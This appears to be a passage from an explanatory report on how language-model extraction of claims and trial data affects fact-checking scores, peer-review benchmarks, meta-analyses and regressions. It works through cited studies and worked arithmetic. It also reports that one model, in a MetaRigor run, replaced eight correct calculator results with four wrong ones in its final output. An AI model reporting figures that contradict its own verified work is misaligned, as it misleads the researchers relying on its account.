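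*MedRAGChecker* (2026) found invented claims in 3 of 50 sets extracted from biomedical answers. It describes them as caught because the checking step marked them unsupported. But when the checker correctly rejects an invented claim, the system's score drops for a statement it never made, which is how the quiz summary ends up with 8/11.

### Testing entailment, coverage and context

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) compared their own extractor, Claimify, with three others on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. All four ran on GPT-4o and together produced about 73,000 claims.

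The first test, entailment, checked whether the claim must be true if the text is true. For the second, coverage, GPT-4o divided each sentence into pieces of information, labelled each piece as checkable or not, and looked for it among the claims. For example, an extractor should keep both numbers from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" and leave out "iconic".

The third test concerned missing context. One sentence said that John Smith had supported government regulations in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. An extractor might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search could then return evidence that he opposes regulations on AI, and the checker would reject a claim drawn from a true sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore restored as much context as possible to each claim and checked whether the verdict changed. The last column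 gives the total for changes in both directions when the checker used Google Search.

| Extractor | Claims entailed by the text | Checkable content covered | Verdict changed with full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |

VeriScore's extractor distorted almost nothing but omitted 44% of the checkable content. DnD omitted the least but distorted the most. Claimify did well on both measures, although it discards a sentence if the context doesn't make its meaning clear.

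With every extractor, missing context changed about one verdict in eight or nine. Some claims also passed for the wrong reason. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" came from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, but evidence about a man who designs buildings would also support it.

GPT-4o both extracted the claims and graded them, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes. The researchers reviewed samples of 80 for each test and mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels.

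### The same answers at 32% and 82%

Medical advice is harder to split into claims than biography, because much of it is conditional. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence telling a patient that doctors may suggest a specialist if certain tests are rare. FActScore's method turned the condition into a fact: "The tests are rare."

Huang and colleagues call this a hallucinated claim. They list five other faults:

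- an unverifiable claim, such as "I spoke to your doctor"
- an incomplete claim, which has lost its condition or qualifier
- a claim with the wrong structure, such as a command
- a context-dependent claim, such as one about an unexplained "they"
- a redundant claim, which gives one fact extra weight in the score

They treat omission separately, and estimate it from how often an extractor returns nothing. Two annotators applied the other categories to claims extracted from three chatbot answers, and accepted 14 of the 75 claims from FActScore's method, 28 of 39 from MedScore's and 9 of 10 from VeriScore's. Three answers are too few for reliable rates, but the number of claims extracted from the same text varied widely between methods.

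The scores depended on which method extracted the claims and what the claims were checked against. GPT-4o used its own knowledge to judge claims from 300 answers that a chatbot had rewritten from doctors' replies on Reddit. The average score was 32% with FActScore's claims, 70% with MedScore's and 82% with VeriScore's. When another model checked the claims against the doctors' original replies, the averages were 81%, 93% and 94%. A factuality score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator names both the extractor and the source used to check the claims.

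Huang and colleagues say VeriScore scores higher than their own method because it extracts fewer claims, which makes the denominator smaller. That can't be the full explanation, because dropping true and false claims at equal rates would leave the share of true claims unchanged. VeriScore's extractor must have dropped claims that were more likely to fail, or done better on the claims it kept. The averages also exclude the 44 answers from which it extracted nothing.

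Huang and colleagues used a second set of answers, from Yahoo, to measure what share of extracted claims came from passages that people had marked as checkable. VeriScore's method scored highest at 82%, compared with 65% for MedScore's and 60% for FActScore's. When they gave a score of −1 to every checkable answer with no extracted claims, VeriScore's method fell to last place with 47%. This penalty is severe, and a milder one might not have changed the order.

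### PRISM: from extraction errors to rankings

In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) traced extraction errors through to the final ranking. Their benchmark scores peer reviews that people and five automated reviewers wrote for 600 machine-learning papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite extracts statements from each review and labels them, and fixed formulas turn the labels into scores.

Each score is based on a different kind of statement in the review. For depth, the model extracts arguments and measures how much of the review is evidence. For novelty, it extracts remarks on the paper's originality and compares them with earlier literature. For flaws, it checks each alleged flaw against the paper and calculates what share of the known flaws the review caught. For constructiveness, it rates individual comments on qualities such as specificity and tone.

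Researchers then audited a sample of the extractions. They judged whether each extracted statement was of the right kind and whether the model had missed an important statement in the review. Phan and colleagues removed the invalid statements and recalculated the scores. They compared the old and new rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

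| Extracted statements | Valid | Reviews with an important omission | Shift in score | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 90% | 25% | At most 0.017 | 1.00 |
| Comments, for constructiveness | 90% | 37% | At most 0.017 | 1.00 |
| Arguments, for depth | 85% | 37% | 0.029 | 0.73 |
| Novelty claims | 42% | 35% | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Six kinds of reviewer form 15 pairs, so a τ of 0.33 means that five pairs switched order. For depth, two pairs did. More than half of the extracted "novelty claims" were invalid, mostly because they were not judgements of novelty. Removing those statements raised the human reviewers' novelty score and roughly halved the gaps between human and automated reviewers.

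The design helps explain why the damage didn't spread to other scores. The four extractions are separate, so a false novelty claim never enters the flaw score. The model also discards any alleged flaw that the paper doesn't support, which further protects the flaw score.

The spread of the reviewers' scores also matters. Their novelty scores all lie between 0.77 and 0.85, so a shift of 0.06 can easily reorder them. Their recall of critical flaws ranges from 0.20 to 0.64, so a shift of 0.017 makes little difference.

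Better extraction alone would not have fixed the novelty score, because the ranking was also unstable for other reasons. When Phan and colleagues reran the same prompts on 30 papers without any correction, τ was −0.20. The literature search found only 34% of the works that reviewers had cited, and the auditors considered the evidence sufficient for just 17% of the novelty claims.

The reassuring result for flaws mainly concerns invalid statements, because the recalculation included only corrections that needed no new judgements from the model. Adding a flaw that the extraction missed would require the model to check it against the paper and rate its severity. The effect of the omissions in a quarter of the reviews is therefore largely untested.

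Those omissions could matter because the list of known flaws contains only what the model extracted from all the reviews. Of the flaws that people raised, 83.6% were raised by only one reviewer. Suppose a paper has ten known flaws, and reviewer A found four of them and reviewer B found four others. If the model drops a flaw that only A raised, the list shrinks to nine. A's recall falls from 40% to 33%, while B's rises from 40% to 44%.

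### Judging papers that AI wrote

Researchers also use claim extraction to look for errors in papers written by AI. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a short overview of each of 51 published papers, with its tables, figures, references and any available code, and had them write the full paper. GPT-5.4 then extracted the checkable claims from each generated paper and compared them with the original, and Claude Code re-examined any claims that seemed to contradict the original.

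The result is a count of serious contradictions per paper, not a share. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 10.4 and Codex with GPT-5.4 averaged 3.0, but Claude Code's papers covered the originals' key points better.

Miyai and colleagues checked 97 of the flagged claims by hand and found that 96% were real errors. They did not measure how many errors the method missed, because finding them all would have taken too much work. They argue that precision alone is enough for comparing agents, but this holds only if the method misses errors at similar rates for each agent. Claude Code averaged 10.4 flagged claims and Codex averaged 3.0. Even if the method caught every error by Claude Code, it would have to miss more than 70% of Codex's to reverse the order. A team of Claude agents averaged 9.8, and a much smaller difference in miss rates could account for its lead over the single agent.

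Claude Code's second check can only remove error flags, so it reduces false positives but doesn't catch missed errors. The categories also favour plausible inventions, because a claim that is absent from the original counts as neutral if it is reasonable and consistent with the original. In a reconstruction of the quiz paper, the sentence about graders might well be neutral and so not count as an error.

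*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports written by AI, tests for missing claims. It uses GPT-5 to judge whether the claims extracted from a paragraph cover each claim on that paragraph's reference list.

Only a reconstruction exercise has an original paper to check claims against. In new research, the claims have to match the experiments, and a reviewer who reads only the manuscript can't tell whether they do. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warns that AI reviewers would not notice even if all of a paper's ablation studies (tests that remove one component at a time) were fabricated. It recommends also giving these reviewers the code and result files.

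### Copying claims word for word

An extractor that rephrases claims can also correct them. Suppose a text contains the claim that water boils at 90 °C at sea level. A model trained on the correct figure may write 100 °C in the extracted claim without noting the change. In a text with ten claims and two errors, one such correction raises the score from 80% to 90%, slightly more than dropping the false claim would.

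*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) tells the extractor to copy each claim exactly as written, even if it seems wrong or contradictory. A program can then confirm the copy with a text search. The paper does not compare copying with rephrasing, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

A sentence copied without its context, such as "He voted against it", no longer shows who voted or on what, and the checker may match it to the wrong person. Oukelmoun and colleagues identify pronouns separated from their referents as the main bottleneck in their system, because they produce false contradictions. These errors are especially harmful because the system flags a whole response if even one claim is contradicted. On news summaries, the system caught at least 96% of the unfaithful ones, but about four in ten of the summaries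 it flagged were faithful.

As a compromise, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a prompt that requires claims exactly as stated, except that "he" or "it" is replaced with a name if the text supplies one. However, the prompt also includes an instruction to extract the factual association from hedged wording such as "may be". An extractor following that instruction could turn "quizzes may slow forgetting" into "quizzes slow forgetting". Claimify instead puts its additions in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so readers can tell the copied words from the inferred ones.

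Copying does not prevent omissions. Oukelmoun and colleagues allow at most ten claims per response, which may be enough for a short summary, but the responses in Rajendhran and colleagues' data contain 16 to 20 claims on average. The extractor also has to choose the right words to copy. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions by copying passages from research papers. The best model, a small one trained for the task, reached a word-level F1 of 53.6% against the passages that human experts had marked. The best general language model reached 48.7%.

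## When extracted data feed a meta-analysis or a regression

A meta-analysis takes one result from each trial on a question and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise trials. For an outcome such as death, the result is often a risk ratio, which is the share of treated patients who died divided by the share of control patients who died. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment. The reviewer works with logarithms, so that a halving and a doubling of the risk cancel out, and calculates

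pooled log ratio = Σ(yᵢ / vᵢ) ÷ Σ(1 / vᵢ)

where yᵢ is the log risk ratio of trial i and vᵢ is its variance. If a of n₁ treated patients and c of n₂ control patients died, the variance is roughly 1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₂. (A random-effects analysis also adds an allowance for real differences between trials to every vᵢ.) Four extracted numbers therefore determine both what a trial contributes and how much it counts, and an error in one of them can change both.

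### MetaRigor

Choosing the right four numbers is hard because a single trial may report deaths in hospital and deaths after 90 days, for everyone enrolled or only for those who completed the treatment, and these results may be spread over an article, a supplement and a registry entry. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to keep track of which result is which from extraction to the finished review.

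MetaRigor first gathers all the documents from one trial. The researcher specifies each result they want, called a target, by its comparison, population, outcome, time point and conditions of analysis. A model then extracts what the documents report and decides separately whether each reported result matches a target. The model's instructions, which Xie and colleagues call a task contract, forbid it to substitute numbers from another time point or group, and let it answer "unresolved". Ordinary programs do the arithmetic and check that every number points to a passage that exists.

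Xie and colleagues tested extraction on the trials in ten published reviews. They compared MetaRigor with two general coding agents (Codex CLI and OpenHands CLI) and two pipelines built for meta-analysis (meta-pipe and Manalyzer). All five systems ran first on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and then on GPT-6.1 Terra. Of 405 combinations of trial and target, 195 had a reported result. An extracted result counted as right only if every number in it was right, and any result given for a target the trial had not reported counted as wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

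| System | DeepSeek: right | DeepSeek: wrong | Terra: right | Terra: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRigor | 170 (87%) | 29 | 134 (69%) | 10 |
| Codex CLI | 165 (85%) | 30 | 120 (62%) | 6 |
| OpenHands CLI | 140 (72%) | 39 | 115 (59%) | 8 |
| meta-pipe | 79 (41%) | 24 | 57 (29%) | 1 |
| Manalyzer | 63 (32%) | 1 | 58 (30%) | 3 |

Changing the model had a larger effect than changing from Codex to MetaRigor. With Terra, every system found fewer of the results, and all but Manalyzer also returned fewer wrong ones. MetaRigor returned 36 fewer correct results and 19 fewer wrong ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile for a meta-analysis depends on which results are missing.

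When Xie and colleagues removed parts of MetaRigor, extraction got only modestly worse. Without the task contract, MetaRigor on DeepSeek got 162 results right and 40 wrong. The rule that every number needs a valid source location had a smaller effect, rejecting six wrong results and four right ones.

The contract and the programs helped more in the later stages. When judging each trial's risk of bias, MetaRigor agreed with the human reference on 71% of points, compared with 49% without the contract. It recognised nine of 13 high-risk results, but only two when the model had to apply rules that a program normally applies. In one run without the contract, the model used a calculator eight times while grading the certainty of the evidence. All eight answers were right, but the model replaced four with wrong ones in its final output.

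Xie and colleagues also had four of the systems take seven reviews from extraction to a finished manuscript. Codex extracted almost as well as MetaRigor, with an F1 of 86% against 87%, but its manuscripts reported only 45% of the expected facts correctly, compared with 92% for MetaRigor. The developers were testing their own system on few reviews, and MetaRigor's lead of five results in extraction is too small to rank it above Codex on that task. The gap in the manuscripts is much harder to attribute to chance.

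### The right numbers for the wrong outcome

Two of the errors that Xie and colleagues traced come from trials of thrombectomy, a procedure in which doctors use a catheter to remove the clot that caused a stroke. Both trials are included in *Endovascular thrombectomy in acute stroke with a large ischemic core* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a review that pooled six trials of patients with severe strokes.

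The target in the first case was death from any cause within 90 days. For the SELECT2 trial, OpenHands supplied deaths in hospital instead.

| | Deaths in hospital (supplied) | Deaths within 90 days (wanted) |
|---|---|---|
| Thrombectomy | 42/178 = 23.6% | 68/177 = 38.4% |
| Medical care alone | 44/174 = 25.3% | 71/171 = 41.5% |
| Difference | −1.7 points | −3.1 points |
| Risk ratio | 0.933 | 0.925 |
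| 95% interval | 0.65 to 1.35 | 0.72 to 1.20 |

Both risk ratios round to 0.93. The wrong numbers leave out 53 of the 139 deaths, but about as many from each group, so the ratio hardly changes. A reviewer checking the result for anything odd would see a small, uncertain benefit either way, and if she searched the paper for "42/178", she would find it. OpenHands then rated this result as having a high risk of bias, and MetaRigor rated the correct one the same way, so the ratings didn't reveal the error either. The wrong figures stayed in the final supplementary table under the heading of 90-day mortality.

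The error still cuts the absolute benefit by nearly half, from 3.1 to 1.7 deaths avoided per 100 patients. It also doubles the trial's variance, from 0.017 to 0.035, because fewer deaths provide less information, so a simple inverse-variance analysis would give the trial half its proper weight. But the pooled ratio for death would barely change, because SELECT2 has little influence on it. Lin and colleagues report 0.86 with all six trials and 0.84 without SELECT2.

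That was luck. In the quiz paper, the effect is 0.8 after two weeks and (51 − 50) / 15 = 0.07 after twelve, so the same mistake about time points would make a near-zero effect look large.

In the second case, the RESCUE-Japan LIMIT trial, 36 patients in the thrombectomy group had died or needed constant care after 90 days. Meta-pipe reported 58 and used that number in its statistics and manuscript. The Bottom Line's summary of the trial, *Endovascular Therapy for Large Ischemic Stroke*, lists 100 patients in that group. The error raises the group's rate from 36% to 58% and multiplies the trial's risk ratio by 58/36 = 1.61, whatever the rate in the control group.

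If the trial's control patients had this outcome at the same rate as control patients across all six trials (57.8%), the ratio would rise from 0.62 to 1.00, and one of the more favourable trials would appear to show no benefit.

Pooling removes most of the error's effect. Across the six trials, 407 of 940 thrombectomy patients and 538 of 930 control patients had the outcome. The error adds 22 events to the thrombectomy group, raising its rate from 43.3% to 45.6%. Dividing the thrombectomy rate by the control rate gives a risk ratio of 0.75 with the correct data and 0.79 with the error. This method is cruder than Lin and colleagues', but its result for the correct data is close to their 0.74. The reviewer would still conclude that thrombectomy helps, but she would put the benefit at 12 patients in 100 instead of between 14 and 15.

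Xie and colleagues don't explain where the 58 came from. *Decision-making strategies for reperfusion therapies*, another account of the trial, reports that 58% of the thrombectomy group had bleeding in the skull within 48 hours, which in a group of 100 is 58 patients. If meta-pipe used that figure, it attached a real number to the wrong outcome, as happened with SELECT2, rather than inventing one. The match could also be a coincidence.

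### When one trial drops out

Omissions also affect the pooled estimate. Codex did not report 90-day deaths for SELECT2. For another outcome, recovery with no disability, it found results for only one of the six trials, so there was nothing to pool. That failure is obvious, but when only one trial of six is missing, the estimate based on the other five looks complete.

Lin and colleagues recalculated each pooled result with one trial left out at a time, a routine check on whether any single trial dominates. An extractor that missed that trial's result would produce the same numbers, so the check also shows the effect of such an omission. For two of the eight outcomes, whether the result is statistically significant (for a risk ratio, whether the 95% interval excludes 1) depends on which trial is left out.

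| Outcome | Trials pooled | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | All six | 0.86 (0.72 to 1.02) |
| | Without ANGEL-ASPECT | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.99) |
| | Without TESLA | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.98) |
| Early brain haemorrhage with symptoms | All six | 1.65 (1.00 to 2.70) |
| | Without LASTE | 1.73 (1.01 to 2.95) |
| | Without SELECT2 | 1.74 (1.05 to 2.88) |
| | Without TENSION | 1.82 (1.04 to 3.19) |

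Even if every number a model extracts is correct, a reviewer would report that thrombectomy significantly reduces mortality if the model overlooked the deaths in TESLA. If it overlooked the haemorrhages in SELECT2 instead, the reviewer would report that thrombectomy significantly increases bleeding.

These five reversals came from 47 combinations of outcome and missing trial. None of the 35 combinations for the other six outcomes changed significance, because those effects were large and clear. Even in the five cases the estimates moved little, and a reader who looks at the whole interval instead of the threshold would not be badly misled. But reviews often depend on borderline results, and a conclusion of "no significant difference" doesn't show how close the result was to the threshold.

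The reviewer can also use the leave-one-out calculation to decide which papers to recheck first. She should start with any trial whose removal changes the result. This doesn't help with trials the model omitted.

Some trials are lost even earlier, during searching and screening. In a separate test of these steps, MetaRigor recovered the complete set of reports for 22 of 25 studies, and none of the other systems did so for more than 15.

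### The human baseline

People often make the same mistakes. In the largest count, *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) checked all 10,386 sets of trial data in 201 published reviews of treatment side effects against the original sources. They could not reproduce the data for 17.0% of the trials. The share of meta-analyses with at least one such error was higher, at 66.8% of 829, because each meta-analysis combines many trials.

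About half of the errors were wrong numbers. For example, one review counted 482 patients with heart failure in a trial's treatment group when the trial reported 68. The 482 were patients who had stopped treatment because of toxicity, so a human reviewer had made the same mistake as OpenHands did with SELECT2. Another 30% of the errors were untraceable numbers, usually because the outcome was poorly defined. In 12.5%, the reviewers entered zero events for an outcome that the trial did not report. This is tempting because a side effect that isn't mentioned may well not have occurred, but it counts as fabrication as the term is used here.

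What did the errors do to the results? Xu and colleagues corrected and reran 288 meta-analyses that contained errors but no untraceable numbers.

| Change after correction | Meta-analyses (of 288) |
|---|---|
| Estimate moved by at least 20% | 37 (12.8%) |
| Estimate moved by at least 50% | 13 (4.5%) |
| Gained or lost statistical significance | 19 (6.6%) |
| Switched between benefit and harm | 10 (3.5%) |

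Side effects are a hard test because the event counts are often very small. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial with 50 patients in each group, where two patients died with treatment and one died without it. Recording one death instead of two in the treatment group lowers the risk ratio from 2 to 1.

Smaller studies show the same pattern. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes one in which half of a set of Cochrane reviews contained errors. All of the errors changed the pooled results, but none changed a review's conclusions. It also describes a comparison of three reviews of the same hip-replacement trials. Up to 42% of the entries for an outcome differed from the reference, but the pooled risk ratios differed by at most 0.05. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* also found mostly small discrepancies that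 seldom altered the interpretation.

Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, repeated ten meta-analyses without knowing the original results. In eight, the pooled estimate or the width of its interval differed from the original by more than 10%. Only one differed in direction or significance, because the replicators had wrongly excluded a study. After they resolved the discrepancies they could, five meta-analyses still differed by more than 10%, but none differed in direction or significance. Few of the discrepancies were mistakes by the original reviewers. Of the 27 in the extracted data, three were reviewer errors, while seven arose because the review hadn't explained how to choose among several eligible results. MetaRigor's targets are meant to solve this last problem, which long predates language models.

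Hamilton and colleagues cite an older, less reassuring study that re-examined 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. It found 80 extraction errors, 22 eligible trials that the reviewers had missed and 35 that they should have excluded. Correcting all of these reversed the statistical significance of four of the 16 meta-analyses. It isn't possible to tell from the study how much each kind of mistake contributed, but reversals were several times more common than in Xu and colleagues' data, where most of the errors were wrong numbers in trials that the reviewers had correctly included.

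Even the thrombectomy review contains an error. Its table of trial characteristics lists the TESLA trial groups as 75 and 63 patients, but the percentages further down the same column imply about 152 and 148. The 75 and 63 are apparently the numbers of women. The error did not affect the results, since the pooled totals of 940 and 930 are too large to have come from those figures.

### Errors that all point the same way

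Evidence from human extractors supports the conclusion that extraction errors are common and mostly harmless, but only for the kind of errors that people make. When Xu and colleagues corrected their 288 meta-analyses, 151 estimates went down and 137 went up. Different people had made different mistakes, and many of these presumably cancelled out within a meta-analysis as well.

Suppose a meta-analysis pools 20 equally weighted trials, and an extraction error typically shifts each trial's log risk ratio by 0.2, or about 22%. If the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the pooled result is off by about 0.2/√20 = 0.045, or under 5%. If the model makes the same mistake in every trial, the pooled result is off by the full 22%. Adding trials reduces the error in the first case but not in the second, where the narrower confidence interval makes the reviewer more certain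 of a wrong result.

A model that extracts data from every paper using the same instruction could well make the second kind of error. If it tends to extract the first time point a paper mentions, it will do so throughout, and a meta-analysis of classroom quizzes would report the benefit measured at two weeks as though it lasted.

People also make a different mix of errors than models do. *Frequency of data extraction errors* describes an experiment in which 14% to 16% of human entries were inaccurate and 10% to 12% were missing. Models' errors tend much more towards omission, as they did in Oami and colleagues' sepsis trials. The human studies therefore offer limited guidance on how a pooled effect changes when most of the errors are omissions.

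How missing results change an analysis depends on why they are missing. Suppose 20 studies tested whether the benefit of quizzes lasts twelve weeks. Ten found an effect of 0.4 and state it in the text, and ten found no effect and show this only in a figure. The average across all 20 is 0.2. A model extracts 14 of the 20 results.

| | Lasting-effect studies found | No-effect studies found | Pooled effect |
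|---|---|---|---|
| Misses results evenly | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.20 |
| Misses results in figures more often | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.26 |

Recall is 70% in both rows, and every extracted number is correct. The second row overstates the effect by nearly 30%. In general, when studies carry equal weight, the bias is

bias = covariance of the chance of recovery and the effect ÷ average chance of recovery

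which here is 0.04 / 0.7 = 0.057. If recovery has nothing to do with the size of the effect, the covariance is zero and the omissions cost only precision.

Omissions can bias a analysis much as publication bias does, except that the disappointing results have been published and the software misses them. This happens if models miss data in figures and badly converted tables, and papers tend to put their weaker results there. The first condition is well supported. Most of the alloy data missing from Ghosh and colleagues' extraction were in figures and badly converted tables, and Snelleman and colleagues' model read plots unreliably. The second condition seems likely for secondary outcomes but may not hold in every field. None of the extraction studies discussed so far measured the two together.

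A reviewer can check for it in her own data by comparing the effects in any omitted results her audit finds with the effects in the results the model found. Recall alone can't distinguish the two rows of the table.

### A count that looks right

Many projects record whether each paper reports some finding instead of pooling effects. They then count the papers that report it, or relate the finding to something else, such as the publication year or the number of citations. Omissions and fabrications partly cancel in a count, but their effects add up in a regression.

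In a hypothetical set of 10,000 papers on teaching methods, 20% report that a benefit faded over time. The extractor misses this finding in 30% of the papers that report it and fabricates it in 5% of those that don't.

| | Extractor reports fading | Extractor does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper reports fading | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Paper does not | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 |

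The estimated share is 18%, close to the true 20%, but 1,000 papers have the wrong label. The estimate is close only because 400 fabrications partly offset 600 omissions.

Now suppose papers that report fading get 20 citations a year on average and the others get 10. A researcher who had the true labels would find a difference of 10. With the extracted labels, only 1,400 of the 1,800 papers in the first group (77.8%) belong there, so its average is 17.8. The second group includes 600 papers (7.3%) that belong in the first, so its average is 10.7. The difference is about 7, or 70% of the real one.

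The share that survives is

share kept = P(finding | reported) − P(finding | not reported) = 77.8% − 7.3% = 70.5%

It can also be written in terms of the error rates. If π is the true share of papers with the finding, o the omission rate, g the rate of invention among papers without the finding, and q the share that the extractor reports, then

share kept = π(1 − π)(1 − o − g) / [q(1 − q)] = (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.65) / (0.18 × 0.82) = 70.5%

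The same error rates distort results far more when a finding is rare. If only 2% of papers report it, the extractor would find 140 of the 200 real cases and invent 490, because the 5% invention rate applies to the 9,800 papers that don't report it. The extracted share would be 6.3%, about three times the true share, and a regression would recover only 22% of the true difference.

If the finding is what the researcher wants to explain, the extracted difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − o − g, or 65%. If fading appeared in 10% of older papers and 30% of newer ones, the extracted rates would be 11.5% and 24.5%, a rise of 13 percentage points instead of 20.

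All of this assumes that the errors are unrelated to the other variable, in which case the researcher underestimates real relationships but doesn't create false ones. When the errors are related to it, she can find a relationship that doesn't exist. Suppose fading makes no difference to citations: half the papers with the finding get 15 citations and half get 5, and the same is true of papers without it. The extractor misses the finding in 10% of the well-cited papers and 50% of the others, perhaps because the well-cited ones state their results more plainly. The overall omission rate is still 30% and the count is still 18%. But the papers it labels as fading now average 11.1 citations and the rest average 9.8, and with 10,000 papers that gap would look highly significant.

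### Wrong conclusions from model-made labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors by language models lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies with 18 models, used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. The errors included finding relationships that weren't there, missing real ones, and getting the direction of an effect wrong.

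More accurate models lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it, and conclusions were least reliable where effects were small. A researcher could also get the answer she wanted through her choice of model and the wording of the instruction. With a few models and a few rewordings, the team could make almost anything look statistically significant.

The 31% should not be applied to scientific papers. The models labelled social-science texts, where the categories often call for judgement. Deciding whether a post is hostile, for example, is harder than deciding whether a trial randomised its patients. The human labels used as the truth also contained errors, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The arithmetic still applies, because a wrong label affects a regression in the same way whether it describes a post or a paper.

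### Correcting the estimate with a checked sample

A researcher can remove this bias without relabelling everything. She draws a random sample of papers, as for an audit, labels it by hand and uses it to estimate how far off the model is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) worked out the general theory in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a proportion, it comes to

corrected share = model's share in all papers + (human share − model's share in the sample)

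Suppose she checks 200 of the 10,000 papers. By her reading, 39 of them (19.5%) report fading, and the model labelled 34 (17%). The model is 2.5 points too low in the sample, so she adds 2.5 points to its overall figure:

18% + (19.5% − 17%) = 20.5%

The correction is right on average even if the model is useless, because the sample is random, but a good model makes the corrected estimate more precise. Suppose the 200 papers contain 12 omissions and seven inventions. The corrected estimate then has a 95% interval of about ±4.3 points. The 200 hand labels alone would give 19.5% ± 5.5 points, and it would take about 330 of them to match the corrected estimate's precision. The model's uncorrected labels give 18% ± 0.8 points, a much narrower interval that doesn't contain the true 20%.

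Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to regressions in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, under the name design-based supervised learning. Each unchecked paper keeps the model's label, 0 or 1. Each checked paper gets

model's label + (human label − model's label) / chance of being checked

Each paper has a 200/10,000, or 2%, chance of being checked, so each checked paper stands for 50. A checked paper in which the model missed the finding gets a value of 0 + 1/0.02 = 50, and one in which it invented the finding gets 1 − 50 = −49. These values make no sense for a single paper, but they average out correctly. The 12 omissions and 7 inventions add (12 − 7) × 50 = 250 to the model's 1,800, for a total of 2,050 papers, or 20.5% again. The researcher can then use the new values as the outcome of a regression, and errors that are related to the other variables no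 longer bias the result.

The correction makes her more likely to miss real effects. Suppose 17% of older papers and 23% of newer ones report fading, with 5,000 papers in each group and 100 of each checked. The corrected difference is 6 points on average, but its standard error is about 4.5 points, so she would detect it only about a quarter of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, she would need to check about 1,000 papers. The uncorrected labels would give a smaller difference of 3.9 points, but with a standard error of 0.8, so she would almost never miss it.

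Uncorrected labels, however, can also show differences that don't exist. If fading appeared in 20% of the papers in both periods, but the model missed 30% of the cases in older papers and 15% in newer ones, the extracted rates would be 18% and 21%. That false rise of three points is nearly four standard errors. Such a gap in omission rates is plausible because older papers are often poor scans. Baumann and colleagues found that the usual corrections reduced false findings mainly by missing more real ones, and did little to lower the overall risk of a wrong conclusion.

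The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. A researcher who checks only the papers that look doubtful will correct those papers and learn little about the rest. Her labels also have to be right, because the method counts every disagreement as the model's mistake. The method also needs a reasonable number of papers. With six trials, as in the thrombectomy review, sampling makes no sense, and the reviewer should check every number that enters the pooled result.

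### Doing without the checked sample

If several models make their mistakes independently, their errors can be estimated without hand labels, from how often the models agree. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to infer observers' error rates from their answers alone, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*.

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose that two models invent nothing and each find 1,400 of the 2,000 papers that report fading. If their omissions are independent, they will have 70% of 1,400, or 980 papers, in common. The researcher doesn't know the total of 2,000, but she can calculate it as 1,400 × 1,400 / 980. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in a second.

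If both models overlook the same figures and appendices, they might have 1,260 papers in common. The calculation then gives 1,400 × 1,400 / 1,260, or about 1,560. The more the models miss the same papers, the fewer papers seem to be missing. Khan and colleagues' two models apparently tended to miss the same values.

More elaborate methods can allow for some overlap, but they have to assume how much. Checking two hundred papers by hand is enough to estimate the amount, which often can't be done from the models' answers alone.
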